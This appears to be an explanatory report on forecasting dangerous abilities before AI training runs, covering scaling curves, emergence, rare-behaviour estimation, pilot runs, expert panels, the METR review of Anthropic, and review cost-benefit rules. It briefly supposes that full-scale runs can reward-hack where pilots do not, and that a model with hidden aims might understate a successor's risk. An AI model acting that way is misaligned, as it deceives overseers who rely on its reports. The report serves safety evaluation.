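Small changes to an experiment could alter the result. Two research groups used CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. One group's scores followed a clean curve, while the other's rose and fell. Their methods differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices. In another comparison, measuring loss on different text reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

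These were ordinary academic tests, so 39% is not an estimate for a leading laboratory's tests of dangerous abilities. But a laboratory can easily make the same check by plotting each past model's score on a hazard test against its loss. If the points do not form a curve, the laboratory cannot extrapolate from them to predict the new run's score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes attempts to improve predictions with more flexible curves and with intermediate measures, such as the probability of the correct answer, and concludes that reliable prediction remains difficult. Reinforcement learning adds a further problem, because it can raise scores while loss hardly changes.

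### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Forecasting is hardest when every small model scores near zero. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By that definition, forecasters cannot predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating smaller models' scores.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the apparent jump might come from the scoring method. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that a score counting only exact answers can jump while the probability of each correct token rises smoothly. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and success at one step doesn't affect the others.

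| Success rate at each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and a model must get all of them right to succeed. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time, a tester who gave it a hundred attempts at the task would see no successes more than half the time. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed on about a third of its attempts. The ability would seem to have appeared suddenly, even if accuracy on each step had improved steadily.

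Critics of this view point out that a smooth measure can improve even when a model has learned nothing useful. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this point about the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answers (lower is better). Suppose each question has four options and the right answers are evenly spread. A model that always gives the first option 100% scores 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, but neither model does better than random guessing.

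Some jumps in capability remain even when researchers use smoother measures. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still found jumps on CommonsenseQA and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, when they scored models by the probability assigned to the right answer. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other examples, including arithmetic and translation tasks.

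A newer explanation is that a model may learn many small skills, each quite suddenly but at different times, so that the total loss still falls smoothly, consistent with scaling laws. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports this with experiments in which the probability of the correct token rose sharply. Changing a few parts of the attention mechanism also brought out an ability before it would have appeared naturally. So the scoring method probably explains some jumps, but it does not explain all of them.

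A run's capabilities also depend partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeated training runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, and tested whether the models could handle longer inputs than those in training. Runs fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, so a researcher with one run at each model size could see either a smooth rise or a jump. Barez and colleagues cite a more reassuring 2025 study, in which repeated runs generally gained abilities at similar stages, although some differed substantially. Given either study's results, a single clean pilot run is weak evidence.

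For a reviewer, the dispute affects what to measure more than whether to worry. If an attack works only when all ten steps succeed, the right-hand column of the table measures the danger, however smoothly the model improved. The left-hand column gives earlier warning, so a team should report partial progress on hazard tests, such as the number of steps completed or the probability of the right answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends separating tasks by difficulty, varying the prompts and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump. Evidence of such changes is still immature. Barez and colleagues found that researchers had identified nearly all these internal warnings after training, when they already knew the outcome.

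### Predicting an ability that small models lack

Snell and colleagues found a way to get information from models that score no better than chance on a task: fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models gained the ability at a higher loss, and so earlier in pretraining, than models that had only seen a few examples in a prompt. With more fine-tuning data, the ability appeared even earlier.

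The researchers varied the amount of data, fitted a curve to the point where the ability appeared, and extended the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave the loss at which a model would gain the ability without fine-tuning. They made the forecasts using checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights, then checked those forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion.

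They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. By that standard, they could predict the change on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using models trained with roughly a quarter of the computation needed for it to appear. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammar, they needed models trained with about half. They acknowledge that OpenAI forecast HumanEval performance from models trained with far less, about a thousandth of the computation, but OpenAI was predicting a skill that small models already had.

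This technique could help with a larger version of a familiar model. It is less suitable for a new architecture because, as Snell and colleagues point out, nobody knows whether a very different design will have the same abilities at the same loss. They also warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents that must combine many skills. Using the technique to forecast results on a hazard test would require training small models in a dangerous skill, so the forecast would need its own safety precautions.

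### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning had no comparable forecasting method until recently. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They found that a model's pass rate usually follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)^s)

R is the pass rate after C units of computation, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. M is the ceiling that the method approaches. H is the computation needed for half the total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is.

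When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems and extended, this curve closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Across three repeats, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02.

These results apply to stable methods and to new problems similar to those in training. The forecasts came from the early part of the same run, so a reviewer could use them at a checkpoint but not before launch. The ceiling can also depend on details that a reviewer might easily overlook. In one setup, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

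*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which the pass rate rises with the logarithm of computation. Both fitted the existing results very well. Forecasts up to twice the computation were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning, which are closer to what an autonomous agent does.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind forecast much further ahead in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), using small agents in two video games. The average game score was a poor basis for forecasts, so they used a version of Elo, the rating system from chess. Two agents play the same levels separately, and the one with the higher score on a level wins it. Forecasts for runs with ten times the computation used for the fit were wrong by about 6 percentage points in win rate. At a hundred times, they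 were wrong by about 11 points, so an agent as good as predicted would have beaten the real one 61% of the time instead of 50%.

An Elo rating measures how well an agent performs relative to other agents, not whether it can do a particular dangerous thing. Zheng and colleagues also found that the trend was interrupted in one game, Craftax, where a larger model did better than a smaller one at a low level of computation, worse at three times that level, and better again at ten times. They think this was because the agents stopped fighting enemies once they learned to enter a dungeon, which temporarily favored the smaller model. They argue against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments, and a self-play run that invents its own tasks is even less likely to follow one.

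Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, compared forecasts across 682 real training runs. Each forecaster saw the first fifth of a run, and most of the language models also saw its settings, description and code. A skill score of 0 meant a forecast was no better than assuming the last observed value would continue, and 1 meant it was perfect. On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, about the same as the best curve-fitting program (0.62). On reinforcement learning rewards, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting program in the main comparison scored 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

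### Behaviour too rare to show up in tests

A model may be capable of something dangerous but do it so rarely that a short test misses it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the worst case from a smaller sample. They measured the probability of a harmful answer to each test question, even if it was tiny, and then looked at how the highest probabilities grew as they included more questions.

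Suppose the worst question in a typical hundred has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in a thousand has a 1 in 1,000 chance. As powers of ten, these are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so the size of the exponent shrinks by a quarter. The method assumes it shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in questions. The worst question in 100,000 would then have an exponent of about −1.7, or a chance of about 1 in 50.

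Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts for the single worst question were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

The method assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the later ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that forecasts can be too low when this assumption fails. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts underestimated how likely each of the eleven models was to begin a response with an offensive word. In theory, large underestimates occur whenever the test set lacks a rare kind of input that real use contains. An exploratory run is likely to produce such inputs,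 because nobody has seen the situations it will create.

Other methods can measure small probabilities with less compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one that creates a less safe version of the model, samples its answers and corrects for the difference between the two versions. It can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. OpenAI simulates realistic use for the same purpose, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this simulation becomes uninformative for very rare events.

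All these methods need a working model, so they cannot predict what a new architecture will do before anyone trains it. They suit a scaffold experiment better, because the model already exists. Suppose agents in the experiment with thirty copies do something seriously wrong once in every 1,000 agent-hours on average. A one-day trial with three copies lasts 72 agent-hours and has about a 7% chance of showing the problem. The full week lasts 5,040 agent-hours and has a more than 99% chance. These figures assume that the agents behave independently, which they may not do once they can read one another's notes.

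### The chance of crossing an alert level

A forecast becomes useful to a reviewer when it includes an error. Suppose a laboratory runs a hazard test on its models and sets an alert level of 60%, the score at which it would want stronger precautions. The team predicts that its new model will score 40%. The standard error describes how far the real score is likely to be from that prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of crossing the alert level is:

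P = 1 − Φ((T − F) / σ)

T is the alert level, F is the forecast and σ is the standard error. Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. With a standard error of 12 points, the alert level is 1.67 standard errors above the forecast (20/12), and the chance of crossing it is about 5%. With a standard error of 25 points, the alert level is 0.8 standard errors above the forecast, and the chance rises to about 21%.

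| Forecast score | Chance of crossing 60% with a standard error of 12 points | Chance with a standard error of 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6% | 12% |
| 35% | 2% | 16% |
| 40% | 5% | 21% |
| 50% | 20% | 34% |

A new method can therefore need a review even if its expected score is lower. For example, a familiar method with a forecast of 40% might have a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, while a new method with a forecast of 30% and the wider error has a 12% chance. A reviewer who compared only the forecasts would examine the familiar method first, even though the new one is more likely to cross.

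A laboratory can estimate the standard error from its past forecasts. If its last five forecasts on the test missed by 8, 14, 10, 5 and 17 points, it can square the misses, average them and take the square root, which gives about 12. Those forecasts probably concerned familiar methods, though. If the new method adds an independent error of 22 points, the combined standard error is the square root of 12² + 22², or about 25.

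It is hard to know how much extra error to add. Zhao and colleagues found that showing a forecaster the results of related runs cut the forecaster's error on loss curves by 39%. A new method has few related runs, so its forecaster loses much of that help. If the same proportion applied to a hazard test, a standard error of 12 points would grow to about 20, and the chance of crossing would be about 15%. The real increase in error could well be larger, because task scores are harder to forecast than loss curves.

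The normal distribution is also only an approximation. With a forecast of 40% and a standard error of 25 points, it gives about a 5% chance of an impossible score below zero. A careful forecaster would use a scale that keeps scores between 0% and 100% and allow for occasional very large misses. The calculation covers only the abilities in the test, and an exploratory run may produce one that nobody thought to include. Human forecasters can help anticipate such abilities, although their accuracy varies.

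### Pilot runs

For an untested method, small pilot runs are usually the main evidence, because results from older methods may not apply and theory rarely gives precise predictions. A pilot shows what the method does to a real model, and it takes little compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, if the data grows in proportion to the model.

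Small models are unusually sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 268 million weights. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 16, they could not estimate one reliably. With 64, they could see one, but it predicted larger models poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

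A rushed pilot can therefore make a powerful method look weak. Suppose a researcher tries a new architecture with four settings, gets mediocre results and concludes that the large version will be harmless. The settings may have been bad. Larger models are less sensitive to the choice of settings, so the full run could do much better than the pilot suggested. A reviewer should ask how many settings the team tried before treating a poor result as reassuring.

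A method that learns quickly and then levels off can also look better in a pilot than one that would overtake it in a longer run. Consider two reinforcement learning methods that start with a pass rate of 20% and have the same steepness (s = 1). One has a ceiling of 50% and takes 2,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. The other has a ceiling of 61% but takes 8,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. After 2,000 GPU-hours the first method leads by 35% to 28%, but after 50,000 the second leads by 55% to 49%. Khatri and colleagues saw this with real methods. For example, letting a model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised its final performance.

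Even careful pilot runs sometimes give an ambiguous answer. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, which differ in where they place the layers that keep the model's internal numbers in a steady range. The newer version, called pre-norm, did better at the sizes they tested. But when they fitted a separate loss floor for each version, the curves implied that the older one would eventually do better at larger sizes. When they assumed a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They favoured pre-norm partly because it was easier to tune. A safety reviewer with the same results would have to consider that either version might turn out stronger.

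The gain from a method can grow with model size, as it did in the *Absolute Zero* self-play experiments. A small model may also be too weak to find a loophole in its reward, so a pilot can show no reward hacking even when the full run will. If the team changes the training data between the pilot and the full run, loss may no longer predict ability as it usually does, which Lourie and colleagues consider perhaps the most important limit of their approach.

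A team can test its forecast before the full run. Lourie and colleagues recommend training at a few well-separated sizes and using the largest to check the prediction from the others. Suppose two small pilots predict that a third, with ten times the computation, will score 22% on the hazard test, and it scores 31%. The forecast was 9 points too low over one tenfold step. If the full run is another two tenfold steps away, the team should correct its forecast upwards and assume an error of at least 18 points. If the corrected forecast is 40%, an 18-point error implies a 13% chance of crossing the alert level. One miss is a crude basis for estimating the error, but unlike the laboratory's older forecasts, it comes from the new method.

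## Asking experts what a run might produce

Statistical forecasts cover only the abilities that a laboratory already tests for, so a reviewer has to ask people about anything else before a run. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine specialists' probability estimates. (It is unrelated to capability elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance in a test.) The structure is needed because in ordinary meetings the most senior person often speaks first, the others settle near that view, and someone with an awkward doubt may keep quiet.

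### Writing the question and collecting answers

Suppose a laboratory plans a self-play run on its best coding model and worries that the resulting model might be much better at hacking. The organiser first turns this worry into a question that can be checked later, such as whether any checkpoint will score at least 60% on the laboratory's hacking test, with the standard scaffold and ten attempts per task. If asked only whether the run is dangerous, experts might each interpret the question differently.

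Loose wording has already caused confusion about AI. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* first had to work out what that could mean. On one reading, the company would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. Someone who spends half the day writing code, and now writes it four times as fast, is only 1.6 times as productive overall (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/4)).

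Once the question is clear, each expert reads the plan, the pilot results and any statistical forecast, then writes down a probability without consulting the others. The organiser circulates the estimates and the reasons for them, usually without names. For example, four experts might point to the pilot's modest gains, while the fifth has noticed that the pilot limited the model to short programs and the full run will not. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate. The organiser combines the second estimates by a rule chosen beforehand and files them with the reasons, so that someone can score them after the run.

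Survey estimates are harder to interpret when the respondents haven't discussed them. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that four of the Anthropic staff surveyed about Mythos Preview gave it a 50% chance of qualifying as a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that such numbers would fall with further discussion. That may be right, but discussion can also raise estimates, and only another round would show which way these would move.

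### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In its classic form, participants never meet. They answer a questionnaire, receive a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, sometimes for several rounds. Anonymity protects a junior researcher who disagrees with the head of the project. But people may move towards the middle of the group's answers only because they can see where it is, so final agreement does not prove that anyone learned anything.

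*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a Delphi survey to connect test scores to real harm. Experts would decide which hacking task a model must be able to complete before it raises a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Testers could then check whether a model completes that task and treat success as a warning sign. The paper recommends doing this work before the final training run, when it causes no delay. Signatories of the EU Code, who already have to estimate when they will reach a higher risk tier, could use a similar panel.

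In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make two rounds of private estimates and talk in between. For a quantity such as a test score, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, then how confident they are that the true value lies in the range. Starting with the extremes discourages experts from settling on one number and adding a narrow margin around it. The discussion is mainly meant to reveal whether experts have read the question differently or know different things, and they don't have to agree at the end. With only two rounds, a laboratory could finish in a few days.

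Delphi and IDEA panels usually count everyone equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives more weight to people who have shown that they know how much they don't know. Alongside the real question, experts answer perhaps ten others whose answers only the organiser knows. For each, they give a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between low and middle 45%, between middle and high 45%, and above the high value 5%. The organiser compares this with what happened:

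X = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in the i-th of the four ranges, and pᵢ is the share expected there. A statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom) converts X into the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

Suppose the true answers to ten questions fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across a careful expert's four ranges. X is 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83. An overconfident colleague gives narrower ranges, and the split is 3, 2, 2 and 3, so X is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002. The method also rewards informative ranges, so experts can't do well by making theirs uselessly wide. It can also give no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.05 would exclude the overconfident colleague, regardless of seniority.

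In 2017, Colson and Cooke used data from 33 studies to compare weighting experts by their performance on questions with known answers against weighting them equally. They tested both methods on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights, and performance weighting did better in 26 of the studies. Cooke has an interest in that result because he developed the method, and the studies mostly concerned fields with more settled facts than AI. A laboratory could score its experts on questions about its old training runs, but some of its staff will remember how those runs turned out.

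### One panel, three answers

Suppose the five revised estimates for the self-play run are 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 30%, and the laboratory has set its threshold for concern at a 5% chance. The mean estimate, 7.7%, is above the threshold, but the median, 2%, is below it.

Another common rule averages the log-odds. The organiser converts each probability p to ln(p / (1 − p)), averages the five results (here −3.51), and converts the average back into a probability. That gives 2.9%, also below the threshold. The table shows how each rule's result differs when one expert's estimate is changed or removed.

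| Change to the panel | Mean | Median | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 2% | 2.9% |
| The 30% expert leaves | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| The 30% expert moves to 15% | 4.7% | 2% | 2.4% |
| The 0.5% expert moves to 0.005% | 7.6% | 2% | 1.2% |

The mean is the right estimate to use if exactly one expert has understood the run and each is equally likely to be that person. The 30% estimate contributes 6 of the mean's 7.7 percentage points. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if all five experts are making noisy guesses from the same information. The median ignores how extreme the outer estimates are.

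None of the rules can show whether the expert who said 30% knows something the others don't. If the others heard the point about short programs and found a mistake in it, 7.7% is probably too high. If they had no reply, they should arguably have raised their own estimates more. When missing a dangerous run would be much worse than doing an unnecessary review, the mean has the advantage that one well-informed expert's high estimate still raises the result noticeably.

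Each rule also lets a different person distort the result. A project member who wants to avoid a delay can more than halve the log-odds figure by writing 0.005% instead of 0.5%, and an estimate of exactly zero would make the panel's figure zero. Under the mean, one alarmed person can reach the bar alone with an estimate of 25%, even if the other four say zero. The laboratory therefore needs to choose its rule before anyone gives an estimate. It should also keep the individual estimates, because a reader who saw only "2.9%" would not know that one of the five people put the chance at nearly one in three.

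### How well people have forecast AI

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who had assumed that advances the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

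Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most, expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

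Other forecasts held up better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. The survey's forecasts were 13 points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. A safety reviewer would mind the Cybench error most. One group's median for the end of 2025 was also higher than the forecast that Todd, a relative optimist, gave for the end of 2026. The choice of panellists can evidently matter as much as how the organiser combines their answers.

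Todd traces the early misses partly to assuming that test scores rise in a straight line, a mistake any panel could make. Scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects the next model to add another two points will guess far too low. Todd also gave too much weight to the chance that progress would fall back to its slower, pre-2024 pace.

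Subject knowledge helps forecasters less than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses forecasts that 169 superforecasters and specialists made in 2022. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so this result is compatible with Todd's finding that AI experts did better on AI. Both results concern public events and benchmarks, so they don't show how well anyone can predict the outcome of a single unusual training run from its plan.

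AI models could join the panel too. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically level with superforecasters on its forecasting test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. A model can answer hundreds of practice questions cheaply, which makes its calibration easy to check. It would be less suited to judging its own successor, since a model with hidden aims might have a reason to understate the risk.

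### What staff and outsiders concluded at Anthropic

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report cited a survey of its employees' judgement as evidence that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence that included its own tests.

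Staff estimates have risen quickly. In February, the median estimate was that Opus 4.6 doubled a researcher's productivity. The estimate for Mythos Preview was fourfold. By October, the average answer in informal emoji polls of staff was about 12 times for the best internal model. Outsiders' estimates have usually been lower. Todd cites an estimate of about 1.6 times from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated a gain of more than twofold from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, assuming the code was as good as before. Some METR colleagues disagreed.

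In November 2026, METR published the most thorough attempt to estimate an AI company's rate of progress from inside. From August to October, Anthropic gave METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, access to internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team did not try the unreleased models. It studied the whole company rather than what one run would produce, but it faced the usual difficulties of an expert panel, with partial measurements and staff who had strong impressions but did not agree on an answer.

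Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the judgement was not unanimous. Benchmark scores implied a rate 1.9 times the old one, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and called this substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher described trying many ideas that people would once have skipped because each took a day or two to code. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

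The staff's 12 and METR's 2 measure different things, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two numbers may be consistent. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers need to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner.

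That is close to 12, but it depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If labour counted for two-thirds of the result instead of half, researchers would need to work only about three to five times as fast, before adjusting for easy ideas. The agreement between Cotra's figure and the polls is therefore weak support for either.

Small differences mattered here because one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI to double the pace of progress. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have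 told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is plausible, and Anthropic did let METR publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But readers still have to trust METR's weighing of the evidence.

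### How far to trust a panel

Colleagues who read the same papers and use the same models do not give independent opinions. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, a panel of n is equivalent to only n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With r at 0.5, a panel of five is equivalent to 1.7 independent experts, and a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than two. In Todd's scoring, most groups erred in the same direction, which suggests that errors about AI are strongly correlated.

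Outsiders help only if they get enough information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If they had sat on a panel with only public evidence, they would probably have been confidently wrong. A laboratory will not give an outside team eleven weeks for every experiment, but it could give two outsiders a morning with the full plan and the pilot results.

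Staff with a stake in a run pose a harder problem, because they often understand it best. The organiser can ask them for facts and reasons but report their estimates separately. If their median is 1% and everyone else's is 8%, the reviewer should find out why before averaging the estimates. Outsiders can also have conflicts of interest. A member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

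The lack of comparable cases is harder to fix. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether 2% or 7.7% was the better estimate of the chance that a run like its self-play experiment would cross the alert level. If it does ten such runs and none crosses the level, it has learned little, because that would happen 82% of the time if the chance were 2% and 45% of the time if it were 7.7%. The probability of fifty uneventful runs would be 36% under the lower estimate and 2% under the higher one, but by then the method would no longer be exploratory.

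To get feedback sooner, the panel can also practise by predicting ordinary results before each run, such as the loss a tenth of the way through or the gain on a coding test. A busy laboratory could score dozens of these predictions in a few months and find out whose ranges are too narrow. Predicting ordinary results well does not guarantee good judgement about a new danger, but if coding scores repeatedly surprise an expert, there is little reason to trust that expert's estimate of a 0.5% chance of a dangerous result.

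The reviewer needs to see any minority view in writing, along with the reason for it. In the self-play example, the expert who gave 30% would write that the pilot had allowed only short programs. The laboratory could then repeat the pilot with longer programs, which might take a day, and ask the panel again.

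## Choosing which proposals to review

A laboratory deciding whether to review a run has to weigh the harm the review might prevent against the specialists' time it would take and the delay to the research team. A panel's estimate that the run has a 2% or an 8% chance of crossing an alert level is not enough on its own to make that decision.

### When a review pays for itself

On a simple cost-benefit view, a laboratory should review a proposal when:

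p × L × e > c

Here p is the chance that the run causes a harmful outcome, L is the loss if it does, e is the share of that loss that a review would avert on average, and c is the cost of the review, including the delay. Suppose c is $200,000, mostly because the team and its reserved chips stand idle for a week. If L is $100 million and e is one half, the review breaks even when p is 0.4% ($200,000 ÷ $50 million). This break-even value changes a lot when the other figures change.

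| Loss | Lowest p that justifies a $200,000 review, if it averts half the loss | The same, if it averts a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4% | 20% |
| $100 million | 0.4% | 2% |
| $1 billion | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| $100 billion | 0.0004% | 0.002% |

The p in this rule is smaller than the chance of crossing an alert level, because a model can cross the level without harming anyone. Suppose a model that crosses the level has a 5% chance of doing $100 million of damage before staff react. A new method with a 12% chance of crossing the level then has a p of 0.6%, which is high enough to justify a review. A familiar method with a 5% chance has a p of 0.25%, which is too low.

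It is easy to overlook e, the share of the harm that a review would avert. A reviewer who notices that a plan gives agents open network access can avert most of the harm by having that access removed. A reviewer looking at a strange new architecture may have no idea what it will do, so e is low, and a laboratory following the rule would skip reviewing the runs that people understand least. That is correct in a narrow sense, since a review has no value if it changes nothing. But the laboratory can apply the same rule to other precautions. Running the experiment on an isolated computer might cost $10,000 and avert most of the loss whether or not anyone understands the architecture.

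### Losses without a price

The rule works for harms whose dollar cost can be roughly estimated, such as a ruined training run or a break-in at another company. It doesn't work for catastrophes. If someone values a catastrophe at $10 trillion, the threshold for review falls to a probability of about 1 in 25 million. Nobody can tell whether an untried method's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 25 million or 1 in a million, so the decision would depend on a made-up number.

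In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms badly. They also warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. A company deciding what to review also has a conflict of interest, because it pays for the review but outsiders would bear most of a catastrophic loss. A manager who counts only the company's own losses will therefore review too little.

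Some industries limit the probability of a disaster instead of putting a price on it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing in American aviation should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

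Campos and colleagues describe such a limit as a budget that a developer can divide among its activities. A laboratory that accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe a year and expected to do 1,000 exploratory runs in that time could allow each run an average chance of 1 in 100,000. The cost rule doesn't limit the combined risk of all runs. If 1,000 runs each had a p just below 0.4%, the laboratory would review none of them and could expect about four $100 million accidents.

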